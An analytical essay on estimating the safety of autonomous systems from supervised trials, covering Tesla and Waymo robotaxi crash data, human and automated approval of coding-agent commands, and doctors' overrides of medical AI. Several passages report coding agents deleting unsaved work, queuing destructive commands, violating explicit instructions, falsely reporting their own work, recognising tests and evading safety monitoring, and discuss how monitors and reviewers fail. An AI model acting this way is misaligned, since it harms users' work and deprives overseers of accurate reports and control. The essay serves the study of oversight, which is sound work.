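Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, counted 24 crashes of driverless Tesla robotaxis in federal reports through September 2026, over nearly 2 million miles.

| Tesla robotaxis | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% interval (miles per crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | about 2 million | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

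The crash rate did not rise after Tesla removed the monitors, and may have fallen. The monitors may have prevented few crashes, or the software may have improved enough to make up for their absence. Tesla also chose where to remove them first, and the driverless cars mostly stay in limited areas, at low speeds and off highways. Without a record of the monitors' takeovers, we can't tell how much each of these contributed.

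The federal reports also show that Tesla's driverless cars had six crashes in May and June and three more in July, the month Tesla claimed 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". Teslarati described the claim as no notable incidents "caused by the vehicles themselves", which suggests that Tesla left out crashes it blamed on others or considered trivial.

The driverless cars crashed roughly once every 50,000 miles through July and once every 100,000 miles in August and September. Motorhead describes a surge in those two months, when the cars had 15 crashes, but mileage grew faster than crashes did. With so few crashes, some of the improvement could be luck.

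The driverless record also allows a rough estimate of how often critical disengagements prevent crashes. Volunteers using version 14.2 in cities recorded one critical disengagement every 696 miles. At that rate, there would be about 2,900 in 2 million miles, a distance over which the robotaxis had 24 crashes. If the two systems were equally good and drove on equally hard roads, fewer than one critical disengagement in a hundred would have prevented a crash. The robotaxis use modified software on easier roads, so the share for customers' cars could be higher.

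### Tesla's zeros

Tesla published its own safety report in October. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the driverless cars covered 3.1 million miles by October 18 without injuring anyone, setting off an airbag, or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions, 4.1 airbag collisions and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

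The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla mentions one crash it excluded for this reason, in which another vehicle struck an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to the hospital. Waymo counts any injury in a crash involving its cars, whoever caused it. By that rule Tesla would have at least one injury crash, still far fewer than nine.

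The airbag result is fairly strong evidence, because human drivers who would average 4.1 such collisions would have none less than 2 percent of the time. The pedestrian result provides almost no evidence, because average human drivers would match it 59 percent of the time. The record also doesn't show that Tesla is as safe as Waymo. A fleet with Waymo's airbag rate would have a 40 percent chance of no such collisions over this distance, but many worse fleets could also have none.

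Critics and Tesla are partly counting different things. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) reports that in the 43 robotaxi crash reports Electrek examined, the median speed was 1 mile per hour and the highest was 29. The data so far suggest that Tesla's robotaxis have frequent minor contacts but a low rate of serious crashes. Slow driving in chosen areas may explain much of that low rate.

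Reports about the Cybercab, Tesla's robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, show how easy it is to confuse supervised with unsupervised operation. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, presents eight crashes as the record of a two-month-old driverless service. According to UA.News, only four happened in driverless service, including one where a pickup truck hit the Cybercab from behind and one where it drove into a pothole. The other four happened with a test driver on board and were worse. One was on a highway at 53 miles per hour, and two caused injuries. The supervised cars were probably driving in harder places, so their crashes are weak evidence about the driverless service.

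The 10 million autonomous miles that Kothari reported in December probably include supervised driving, though Tesla has not said how much. The live counter on Tesla's safety page showed 3.6 million driverless miles on October 25. To reach 10 million by December 2 without supervised miles, the fleet would have needed to average about 167,000 miles a day, more than double its pace in late October.

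### Crashes under remote drivers

In five of the 43 Tesla crashes, a remote operator was driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* lists them:

- In July 2025 in Austin, a monitor could not get the car moving. The remote operator drove it over a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour.
- In January 2026 in Austin, a car under remote control hit a construction barrier at 9 miles per hour.
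- In May 2026 in Houston, one hit a tree stump.
- In August 2026, one touched a parked SUV in Dallas and another hit a dumpster in Austin, both at about 1 mile per hour or less.

Monitors were on board for the first two of the five Tesla robotaxi crashes under a remote driver, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported after Tesla stopped withholding the details. In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the remote operator took over. Motorhead found no crash under a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

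Crashes like these count toward the unsupervised harm rate. If the three from May onward all involved cars without monitors, remote drivers were driving in one of every eight driverless crashes. Takeover records from trials with monitors would tend not to show this risk, because a person in the driver's seat can usually move a stuck car more safely than someone watching a video feed.

### What the companies used to decide

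Waymo says it decides before release whether its cars are ready, then uses crash data to check that decision. It tests each new version of its software and hardware against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behavior and the operations around it. It then explains in a safety case why it considers the remaining risk reasonable.

Some of the evidence comes from simulated conflicts, in which Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These reconstructions provide evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure in road testing, but they cover only the kinds of crashes that human drivers have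 and would not include a car that pulls over with a pedestrian underneath.

Waymo's engineers used takeovers mainly as material for simulation. They could turn each one into hundreds or thousands of variations by changing the speed and position of other road users. In its post on the 2018 figures, Waymo called disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing" because they reveal problems to solve. A company with this view would not make a low takeover rate its main test for release. But Waymo also publicized the falling rate as a sign of progress, and outsiders cannot see how much the rate influenced any particular decision.

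Waymo argues that its good crash record builds confidence that its approval process will also work in new areas. That is reasonable for another city with similar streets, but the same process approved the freeway driving that Waymo later had to stop. A safety case can fail when it leaves out a hazard, and a good record on surface streets does not show whether one is missing.

Tesla has explained its decisions mostly by citing mileage and incident counts and by saying in general terms that it wants more confidence in new software before expanding. Local law clearly mattered too. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its commercial driverless permit there, while Tesla has recorded 562 miles there since 2016. Tesla removed its monitors in Texas and Florida,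 which have fewer restrictions.

### Harms that a supervisor hides

Cruise's failure is one of the problems that a person in the car solves without anyone noticing. When a test car freezes in front of a fire engine, the driver moves it within seconds. The company may record a takeover or nothing at all, and there is no delay to report. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way.

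Fleet-wide failures are even harder to see in a trial. A supervised fleet has at least one human for every car, so if a hundred cars get stuck at once, a hundred people can move them. Waymo has about one remote assistant for every 43 cars. That is enough when cars need help at different times, but the power outage of December 2025 stopped cars all over San Francisco at once. Multiplying the average rate of help requests by the number of cars would not have revealed the problem, because the requests were not independent.

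Other harms involve no collision and might not lead a supervisor to act. NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, though none of these cases involved a crash or an injury, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). A monitor who saw a clear road might have let the car continue, and then neither the takeover record nor the crash record would show the speeding.

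A driver also looks after passengers. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026), Naomi Yarin and Preet Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue that the industry measures the safety of the driving but not the safety of the people a ride affects. A passenger who falls ill, for example, may need someone to notice. Test trips with employees on board would rarely produce this situation, and a count of takeovers would not include it.

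Companies can test for some of these problems directly. On a closed course, they can block a road with a fire engine, cut the data connection to many cars at once, or stage a collision with a dummy and let the software continue. The safety driver must not intervene in these tests, so they can't be run in traffic.

### How few companies there are to learn from

Only three companies have enough data for even a rough comparison, and only Waymo has both a detailed estimate from supervised driving and a long driverless record. Zoox also carries passengers without drivers, and IIHS found 10 police-reportable crashes involving its cars from 2021 to 2024. But IIHS had no mileage for Zoox, so the company's strong takeover record can't be compared with a driverless crash rate. Aurora's public takeover figures come from cars in California in 2019, while its driverless vehicles are trucks in Texas.

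The federal crash reports don't include mileage, and IIHS considers them inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Requiring separate reporting of supervised and driverless miles would take little effort and make Zoox's record usable immediately.

The three companies are also not a random sample, because each removed its drivers when it believed the cars were ready and began in places it had chosen. Their results therefore cannot show how often removing the drivers would have gone wrong at a company with a similar takeover rate but weaker simulations or less carefully chosen streets.

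## Applying the method to software agents

A software agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands, clicking through a website or sending messages. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can check each command before it runs, stop the agent halfway, or reject the finished work. Logs capture most of this, so developers collect millions of records of supervised trials. The five steps from a count to a claim of readiness still apply, but each step changes.

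### Four kinds of event

A user can override an agent by refusing permission for an action, interrupting the agent while it works, correcting it after it finishes, or reverting what it did. The number of overrides counted depends heavily on the definition used. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, treats a question that doubts one of the agent's choices as a correction, but does not treat it as pushback when a user adds information the agent could not have had.

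Two sources give rates for these events. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) covers permission requests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish their logs. In the table, a *turn* is everything the agent does between consecutive user messages.

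| Event | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User refuses a permission request | 3% of requests | Anthropic |
| User interrupts the agent | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| User corrects or rejects the work, or reports a failure | 46% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Agent's code does not survive into the saved project | 41% of the code | Baumann and colleagues |

Estimates of how often the agent is wrong range from almost never, if we count refusals, to almost half the time, if we count pushback. Neither figure measures how often the agent causes harm. The most common type of user in the SWE-chat data is an "expert nitpicker", who has a fixed goal and keeps correcting details. Still, 87.5 percent of sessions scored at least 50 out of 100 for success.

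### Actions, turns or sessions

The analyst has to choose a unit for an agent's exposure, whereas a car's can be measured in miles. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and each user message sets off about ten actions. At those rates, users who interrupt one turn in 20 interrupt once every five sessions, or once every 200 actions.

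Interruption rates can be measured per turn or per action, and the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose a new user interrupts 5 percent of turns and an experienced user interrupts 9 percent. If the experienced user gives fuller instructions, the agent does more in each turn, so the experienced user may interrupt less often per action.

| | New user | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions per 100 turns | 5 | 9 |
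| Actions per turn | 5 | 12 |
| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The experienced user interrupts 80 percent more often per turn but 25 percent less often per action. The table only illustrates the problem, because its inputs come from two Anthropic studies that define experience differently. One counts a user's past sessions, and the other rates the user's skill at the task.

Hours are a worse unit than actions because a faster model does more in an hour and several agents can work for one user at once. But actions differ enormously in importance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, and that one typed command can do the work of many clicks. The analyst can count errors per attempt at one kind of action, as with left turns in driving. For example, the analyst can count wrongful deletions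 per attempted deletion.

The mix of work also shifts quickly. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14 to 21 percent. An analyst comparing the two months would have to reweight the sessions by type of work, just as driving records have to be reweighted by type of road, such as highways and city streets.

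### What the usage data show

The most detailed account of how people supervise agents is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but for agents that other companies had built on its models, it could see only single actions, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude sorted them into categories.

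Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January. This threshold rose smoothly across new model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions mattered as well as the technology. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. It therefore reflects how people use the agent at least as much as how long the agent could safely work alone.

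Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This combination is closer to the evidence that a claim of readiness needs. But the data cover only one company's employees, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

Independent data match some of Anthropic's findings but not others. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had reported more questions than interruptions, especially on complex tasks. The two studies cover different users and may classify stops differently.

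*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions with Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and other agents. About a quarter of the sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two datasets overlap. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Agents working inside a code editor had 0.132 such episodes per turn, compared with 0.051 for agents run from a command line. These rates don't directly measure relative reliability, because people use the two kinds of agent differently and tend to give command-line agents larger jobs.

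### Why interruptions can rise as trust grows

A new user who is asked to approve each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user who has switched off approval requests has to interrupt instead. Suppose an agent heads in the wrong direction in 10 turns out of 100. The first user refuses permission in six of those turns and interrupts in one, while the second interrupts in six. The second user interrupts six times as often, although the agent is the same and the second user catches six mistakes rather than seven.

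Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Part of the pattern may also reflect which users keep using the agent, since people who give up after a few sessions never become experienced users.

Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of interruptions. In 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 percent because they had enough help to continue alone.

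People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. In the data on other companies' agents, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A low count of interventions on complex work may therefore mean that people were supervising less of it.

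### Approval as a habit

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, but Anthropic concludes that many people approve commands by reflex. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, so they are not satisfied with everything it suggests. The approval rate would be fairly good evidence that the agent rarely proposes anything objectionable if users examined each request, but reflexive approvals make it weaker evidence.

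The company tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

When reviewers are this inattentive, the approval rate is almost useless for judging how often an agent proposes dangerous commands. Suppose users approve 97 percent of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4 percent of dangerous ones. The overall approval rate is then 97 percent if the agent never proposes a dangerous command, 96.9 percent if one command in a hundred is dangerous, and 95.9 percent if one in ten is.

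Real users may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and risked nothing by approving commands. But they would have to be far more careful for the approval rate to be informative. If one command in a hundred was dangerous and users caught 90 percent of the dangerous ones, the approval rate would still be about 96 percent.

Whether people keep an agent's code is a similarly weak sign of its quality. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99 percent of the saved code with sessions in which people and agents shared the writing. People kept 65 percent of the agent's output in the first group and 56 percent in the second. Yet an automated scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the first group, though the projects may have differed between the groups.

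### Replacing the person who approves

Anthropic responded by letting a second AI model review actions in place of the user, a setting it calls auto mode. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0 percent. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so combining their review with auto mode would have raised the share caught to 89.6 percent.

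Real dangerous actions are harder to recognize than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 30 percent. The sample includes only actions that someone refused or later flagged, so it omits any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not authorize overwriting its history.

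Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. A chart of refused permissions across that date would show a steep fall even if the agent had not changed, like a chart joining California's old and new takeover reports. But a company can hold an automatic reviewer constant, which it can't do with people's attention. It can keep a fixed version of the reviewer and run it on both old and new logs to connect the two series.

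### Finding out what a refusal prevented

The third step, estimating the harm that supervisors prevented, is sometimes easier for software than for cars. A developer can run a refused command on a copy of the user's files to see what it would have done. This works well for a deletion but badly for an email to a customer, because the email's effect depends on how the customer reacts.

A developer can also plant dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and measure how many the supervisor catches. Nobody could safely test a safety driver this way in traffic. If supervisors catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and a log contains ten catches, the agent probably proposed about 74 dangerous commands, and about 64 went through. This estimate assumes that real dangerous commands are as easy to spot as the planted ones.

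Harm that supervisors fail to prevent is harder to count with software agents than in driving. A car crash is obvious, but a password an agent copied to the wrong place may go unnoticed for months. Tang and colleagues could count only failures that a developer objected to in the conversation. They found 16,118 of these, and 90.5 percent only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 failures caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

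Eleven cases of serious damage in 20,574 sessions is about one every 1,900, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1,000 to 3,700. The real uncertainty is larger because a language model rated the severity, and it agreed with human experts only 64 percent of the time. If it had missed serious damage in one of every thousand remaining episodes, there would be 16 more cases. The figure also doesn't estimate what the agents would have done alone. When the records showed how a problem ended, the agent had fixed it without prompting only 3 percent of the time.

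### One model, many copies

Millions of copies of the same model can run at once, which helps with collecting evidence because each session tests the same system. However, the sessions are not independent. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a 52 percent chance of including a failure if the previous session on the same project included one, compared with 34 percent if it did not.

Clustering of this kind weakens a zero-failure test. Suppose a developer has 10,000 sessions without a harmful event, spread over 100 projects. If the sessions were independent, the upper limit on the rate of harmful events would be one every 3,300 sessions. If a project's features completely determine whether the agent causes harm there, the developer has only 100 independent trials, and up to one project in 33 could be affected. Real sessions probably fall between these two cases.

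Shared faults also cause many losses at once. If a new version misinterprets a common instruction, it can do so at thousands of companies on the same day, before any of them can warn the others. An average harm rate does not show this risk, just as Waymo's average rate of help requests did not predict what happened in the power outage.

A reviewer built on a similar model may have the same blind spots as the agent. Auto mode originally used one of Anthropic's Claude models to check another. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action, but this doesn't help if both models have learned the same mistaken idea of what is safe.

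### New models, open-ended tasks and rare losses

Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, sometimes within months. After each replacement, it is unclear how much the old record still counts. For cars, the same uncertainty could add tens of millions of miles to the required test distance. An agent may also get worse with the same model if the websites and tools it uses change.

The mix of failures can change even as their rate falls. In Tang and colleagues' data, failures per turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share were violations of explicit instructions or false reports about the agent's own work. False reports are especially bad for unsupervised operation, because a user who isn't watching has to rely on what the agent reports.

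Open-ended tasks make it hard to define a setting. A car company can exclude snow or freeways, but a general-purpose agent may receive a request that nobody foresaw. Developers can instead limit what the agent can do. An agent without access to a company's customer database cannot delete it, whatever the task. The agent's permissions act as its operating domain, and each new permission needs its own evidence, just as a new type of road does for a car.

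Rare but large losses are the most serious obstacle. Anthropic describes an internal agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of specialized chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Rare mistakes can account for most of an agent's total cost. If an agent makes a $10 mistake in one session out of ten and a $5 million mistake in one out of 100,000, the small mistakes cost an average of $1 per session and the large ones $50. Yet a trial of 10,000 sessions would have a 90 percent chance of containing no large mistake. In that case, the developer would see about 1,000 small mistakes, fix many of them, and record a rapid improvement while almost all of the expected cost remained.

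### Agents that recognize a test

All the methods described so far assume that a system behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. This is reasonable for a self-driving car, whose software usually has no reason to drive differently when the safety driver leaves. But a language model may be able to infer from its instructions or surroundings that it is in a test, or that a person will check its work.

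Needham and colleagues asked leading models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models behaved deceptively less often when they were aware of being tested.

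By 2026, this had become a major practical problem for safety testing. It also appears outside the laboratory. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9 percent of SWE-chat sessions. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases of its own agents weakening the company's safety monitoring.

More supervised sessions would not solve this problem. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 100,000 sessions when it expects someone to check and once in 1,000 when it does not. We could measure the first rate quite precisely from a million supervised sessions, but we would learn nothing about the second. Even with a perfect estimate of what each intervention prevented, a forecast based on those sessions would understate the rate of harmful actions in unsupervised operation by a factor of 100.

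Records of real work are less likely than staged tests to be distorted by an agent behaving differently when watched, because the tasks are genuine. But an agent that has to ask for permission can infer that a person is probably there. A developer could test whether this affects its behavior by removing such cues in some sessions while a hidden system still blocked dangerous actions. If the agent proposed more dangerous actions in those sessions, the ordinary supervised record would understate the risk of running it unsupervised. Finding no increase would be somewhat reassuring, though a capable agent might suspect the hidden system.

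### Forecasting when an agent could work alone

Anthropic's internal figures show that interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in four months, or about 12 percent a month. If that rate of decline continued, they would reach one per hundred sessions after another 47 months, near the end of 2029, though such a forecast may not be reliable.

This calculation uses two data points, assumes that the type of work stays the same, and projects interventions instead of harm. The agent could become ready much earlier if developers learned to contain its mistakes, or later if people used it for riskier work. Applying Karpathy's "march of nines" to software agents would also require an agreed definition of failure.

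### Relaxing approval as evidence accumulates

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a proposal for *graduated autonomy*. Developers would use data on an agent's performance to decide when it needs less approval, and organizations using the agent would set the level of supervision according to how risky and reversible each action is. Some products already vary supervision by action. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before consequential steps, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

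Suppose a company will stop requiring approval for a type of action once it is 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 10,000 such actions would be harmful. Under the zero-failure test, it needs about 30,000 proposed actions of that type, none of them harmful. At 40 ordinary actions per session, that would take 750 sessions.

Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are much rarer. Anthropic classified 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample as irreversible. At that rate, it would take about 94,000 sessions to observe 30,000 irreversible actions. If the evidence consists of supervisors' refusals, and supervisors catch only 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, it would take about 690,000 sessions. Anthropic's study of seven months of Claude Code use covered about 400,000 sessions.

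Graduated autonomy is therefore practical for frequent, reversible actions, where a company can gather evidence quickly and undo most mistakes. The company would usually have a new model before it had finished testing the old one on rare, irreversible actions. For those, it makes more sense to keep requiring approval, restrict the agent's permissions, or make the actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for an hour.

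When a company stops reviewing an action, it also stops collecting evidence of whether the agent still performs it correctly. It could keep sending a random sample of these actions to a careful reviewer, which would take little effort and avoid tiring people with hundreds of routine requests.

### A formula for the time between reviews

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a formula for how long an automated workflow can run before a person has to intervene:

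T = (C − q − λH) / μ

Quality is the share of outputs that are correct. C is the highest quality the workflow can achieve with its current agents and checks, and q is the lowest acceptable quality. H measures the workflow's unpredictability in bits, and a choice between two equally likely routes adds one bit. λ is the quality lost per bit, and μ is the rate at which quality declines over time. The formula divides the safety margin, which is the numerator, by the rate at which it shrinks.

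In Azevedo's example, a software workflow can reach a quality of 0.86 and needs at least 0.75. Subtracting 0.046 for its complexity leaves a margin of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per unit of time, a person has to intervene after about 5.3 units.

The result is sensitive to small errors. If the achievable quality were 0.83 instead of 0.86, the interval would fall from 5.3 units to 2.8. In practice, it would be difficult to estimate that quality to within three percentage points or to measure a slow decline.

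The formula also gives an average time for quality to fall below the minimum. In Azevedo's model, random variation would make this happen sooner in more than half of cases, so a cautious company would review earlier. In simulations, doubling the rate of decline halved the interval, as the formula predicts, but the predicted times were about 20 percent too long. Those simulations used the same assumptions as the theory, and Azevedo has not tested the formula on a working system.

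The formula's assumptions leave out several problems specific to agents. It counts each output as either right or wrong, so a typing error matters as much as a deleted database. It assumes that quality declines steadily, but replacing a model can change quality suddenly. It also assumes that the reviewer always catches the same share of errors and that the agents do not adapt to the reviewer. The formula could help schedule checks on routine work with many small errors, but it provides no basis for letting an agent take irreversible actions unsupervised.

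Azevedo's more useful contribution is a warning about what he calls *masking*, in which a reviewer's corrections hide an agent's errors. In the same example, 62 percent of one agent's outputs are correct before review and 90 percent afterward. A company that looks only at the final figure would think the agent was ready for more freedom, although almost a third of the correct outputs depend on the reviewer's corrections. He recommends recording quality before and after correction and using the first figure to decide how much freedom to grant.

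### When supervising wears down the supervisor

Graduated autonomy depends on supervisors remaining good enough to judge the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that users are overloaded because they have to pursue a goal while checking a long stream of commands, plans and explanations that arrive faster than anyone can read. People cope with shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As they hand over more work, they practice less and lose some of the skill needed to spot mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then train new models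 on approvals from these overloaded, less practiced users.

The evidence for overload and habit is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell by more than two thirds over a single session, which fits overload and habit but could reverse after a night's rest. Much of the research on lasting loss of skill concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and some of it is preliminary. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users also suggests that at least some of them stay engaged.

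Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and design displays that help people understand what an agent is doing. They want employers to rotate supervisors, teach them to recognize fatigue, and give them regular practice at the work itself. Anthropic draws a different lesson from similar evidence. It automates most approvals but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

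The two approaches are partly compatible, since removing hundreds of routine requests would leave people more attention for the few that matter. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users think carefully when a request matters. But if the automatic reviewer handles nearly everything, its users will get little practice at catching the actions it misses. An employer could check for this by planting a few harmless but dangerous-looking requests each month and tracking how many the supervisors catch.

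## Applying the method to medical AI and other reviewed decisions

When an AI system proposes a diagnosis or a prescription, the reviewing doctor usually has more time to respond than a driver has to avoid a collision. Each case produces a pair of judgments, the system's and the doctor's, and sometimes a later outcome shows which was right. Hospitals, banks and government offices can collect thousands of such pairs from ordinary work. The simplest way to summarize them is the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change.

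### What an override rate measures

An override shows that the reviewer disagreed with the system, but the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. A reviewer can also accept a wrong proposal, which leaves no trace in the override rate. The rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here, e is the share of proposals that are wrong, d is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers override, and f is the share of correct proposals that they override.

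Suppose reviewers override 20 of 1,000 proposals, or 2 percent. It is tempting to conclude that the system is wrong at most 2 percent of the time. But it may have been wrong in 60 cases, of which the reviewers caught 15, while they also rejected 5 correct proposals. The error rate is then 6 percent, and 45 errors reached patients. The same 20 overrides, with the same 15 errors caught, fit very different systems:

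| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors per 1,000 proposals | Errors that reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17 | 2 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 25% | 60 | 45 |
| 10% | 150 | 135 |

More cases would give a more precise override rate but would not show which row is correct. A falling rate is just as ambiguous, because the system may have improved or the reviewers, like safety drivers, may have become less attentive.

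### How much doctors defer

Some reviewers approve by habit, as many users of coding agents do. Others examine the case properly but let the proposal sway their judgment, and experiments suggest this effect can be large.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The radiologists did not rate any X-rays without a suggestion, so the study cannot show how many of these mistakes they would have made anyway.

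Jabbour and colleagues (2023) did include such a comparison in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave written cases of breathing failure to 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed 73 percent correctly on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on barely helped, as accuracy still fell by about 9 points. Doctors may be more careful with their own patients than with written cases, but a company can't assume that its reviewers catch most errors just because they are qualified.

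### Getting an independent judgment

In a *silent trial*, the system runs on real cases, but nobody treating the patient sees its output. Doctors decide as usual, and researchers later compare the doctors' judgments with the system's. The doctors cannot defer to advice they have not seen, so the disagreements include system errors that they might otherwise have accepted. The disagreements also include the doctors' own mistakes, so a panel of experts or a later test has to settle which judgment was right.

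Silent trials work well for X-rays, because the system and the radiologist can read the same image separately. They are harder to run for a chatbot that interviews patients. Its questions also need testing, so patients would have to answer the chatbot and then talk to a doctor who had not seen their answers.

Once doctors are using the system, a hospital can have a second doctor review a random sample of accepted proposals. This doctor should see the patient's records but neither the proposal nor the first doctor's decision. In the example with 60 errors, the first doctors accepted 980 proposals, 45 of them wrong. A blind review of 200 would find about nine errors if the second doctor caught them all. That suggests about 44 errors among the 980, or 59 in total with the 15 that the first doctors caught. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 35 to 97 errors per 1,000 proposals, but it still puts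 the error rate above 2 percent.

Blind review fails when all the doctors share a mistaken belief or lack the same information. Following patients over time can reveal such errors. A hospital can check whether a patient it sent home came back, or whether a later scan found a tumor. But patients can get worse after a correct decision, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove an error.

### The result that an override removes

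When a doctor overrides an AI system's proposal, nobody sees what would have happened if it had gone ahead, just as nobody sees what a test car would have done if its driver hadn't braked. The problem is smaller for diagnoses, because a biopsy can show whether a tumor is there whoever's opinion prevailed. With treatments, the decision changes the outcome. If a doctor refuses to renew a prescription and the patient stays well, the drug might have been harmful or safe. Similarly, when a loan officer refuses a loan that the bank's AI system recommended, the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

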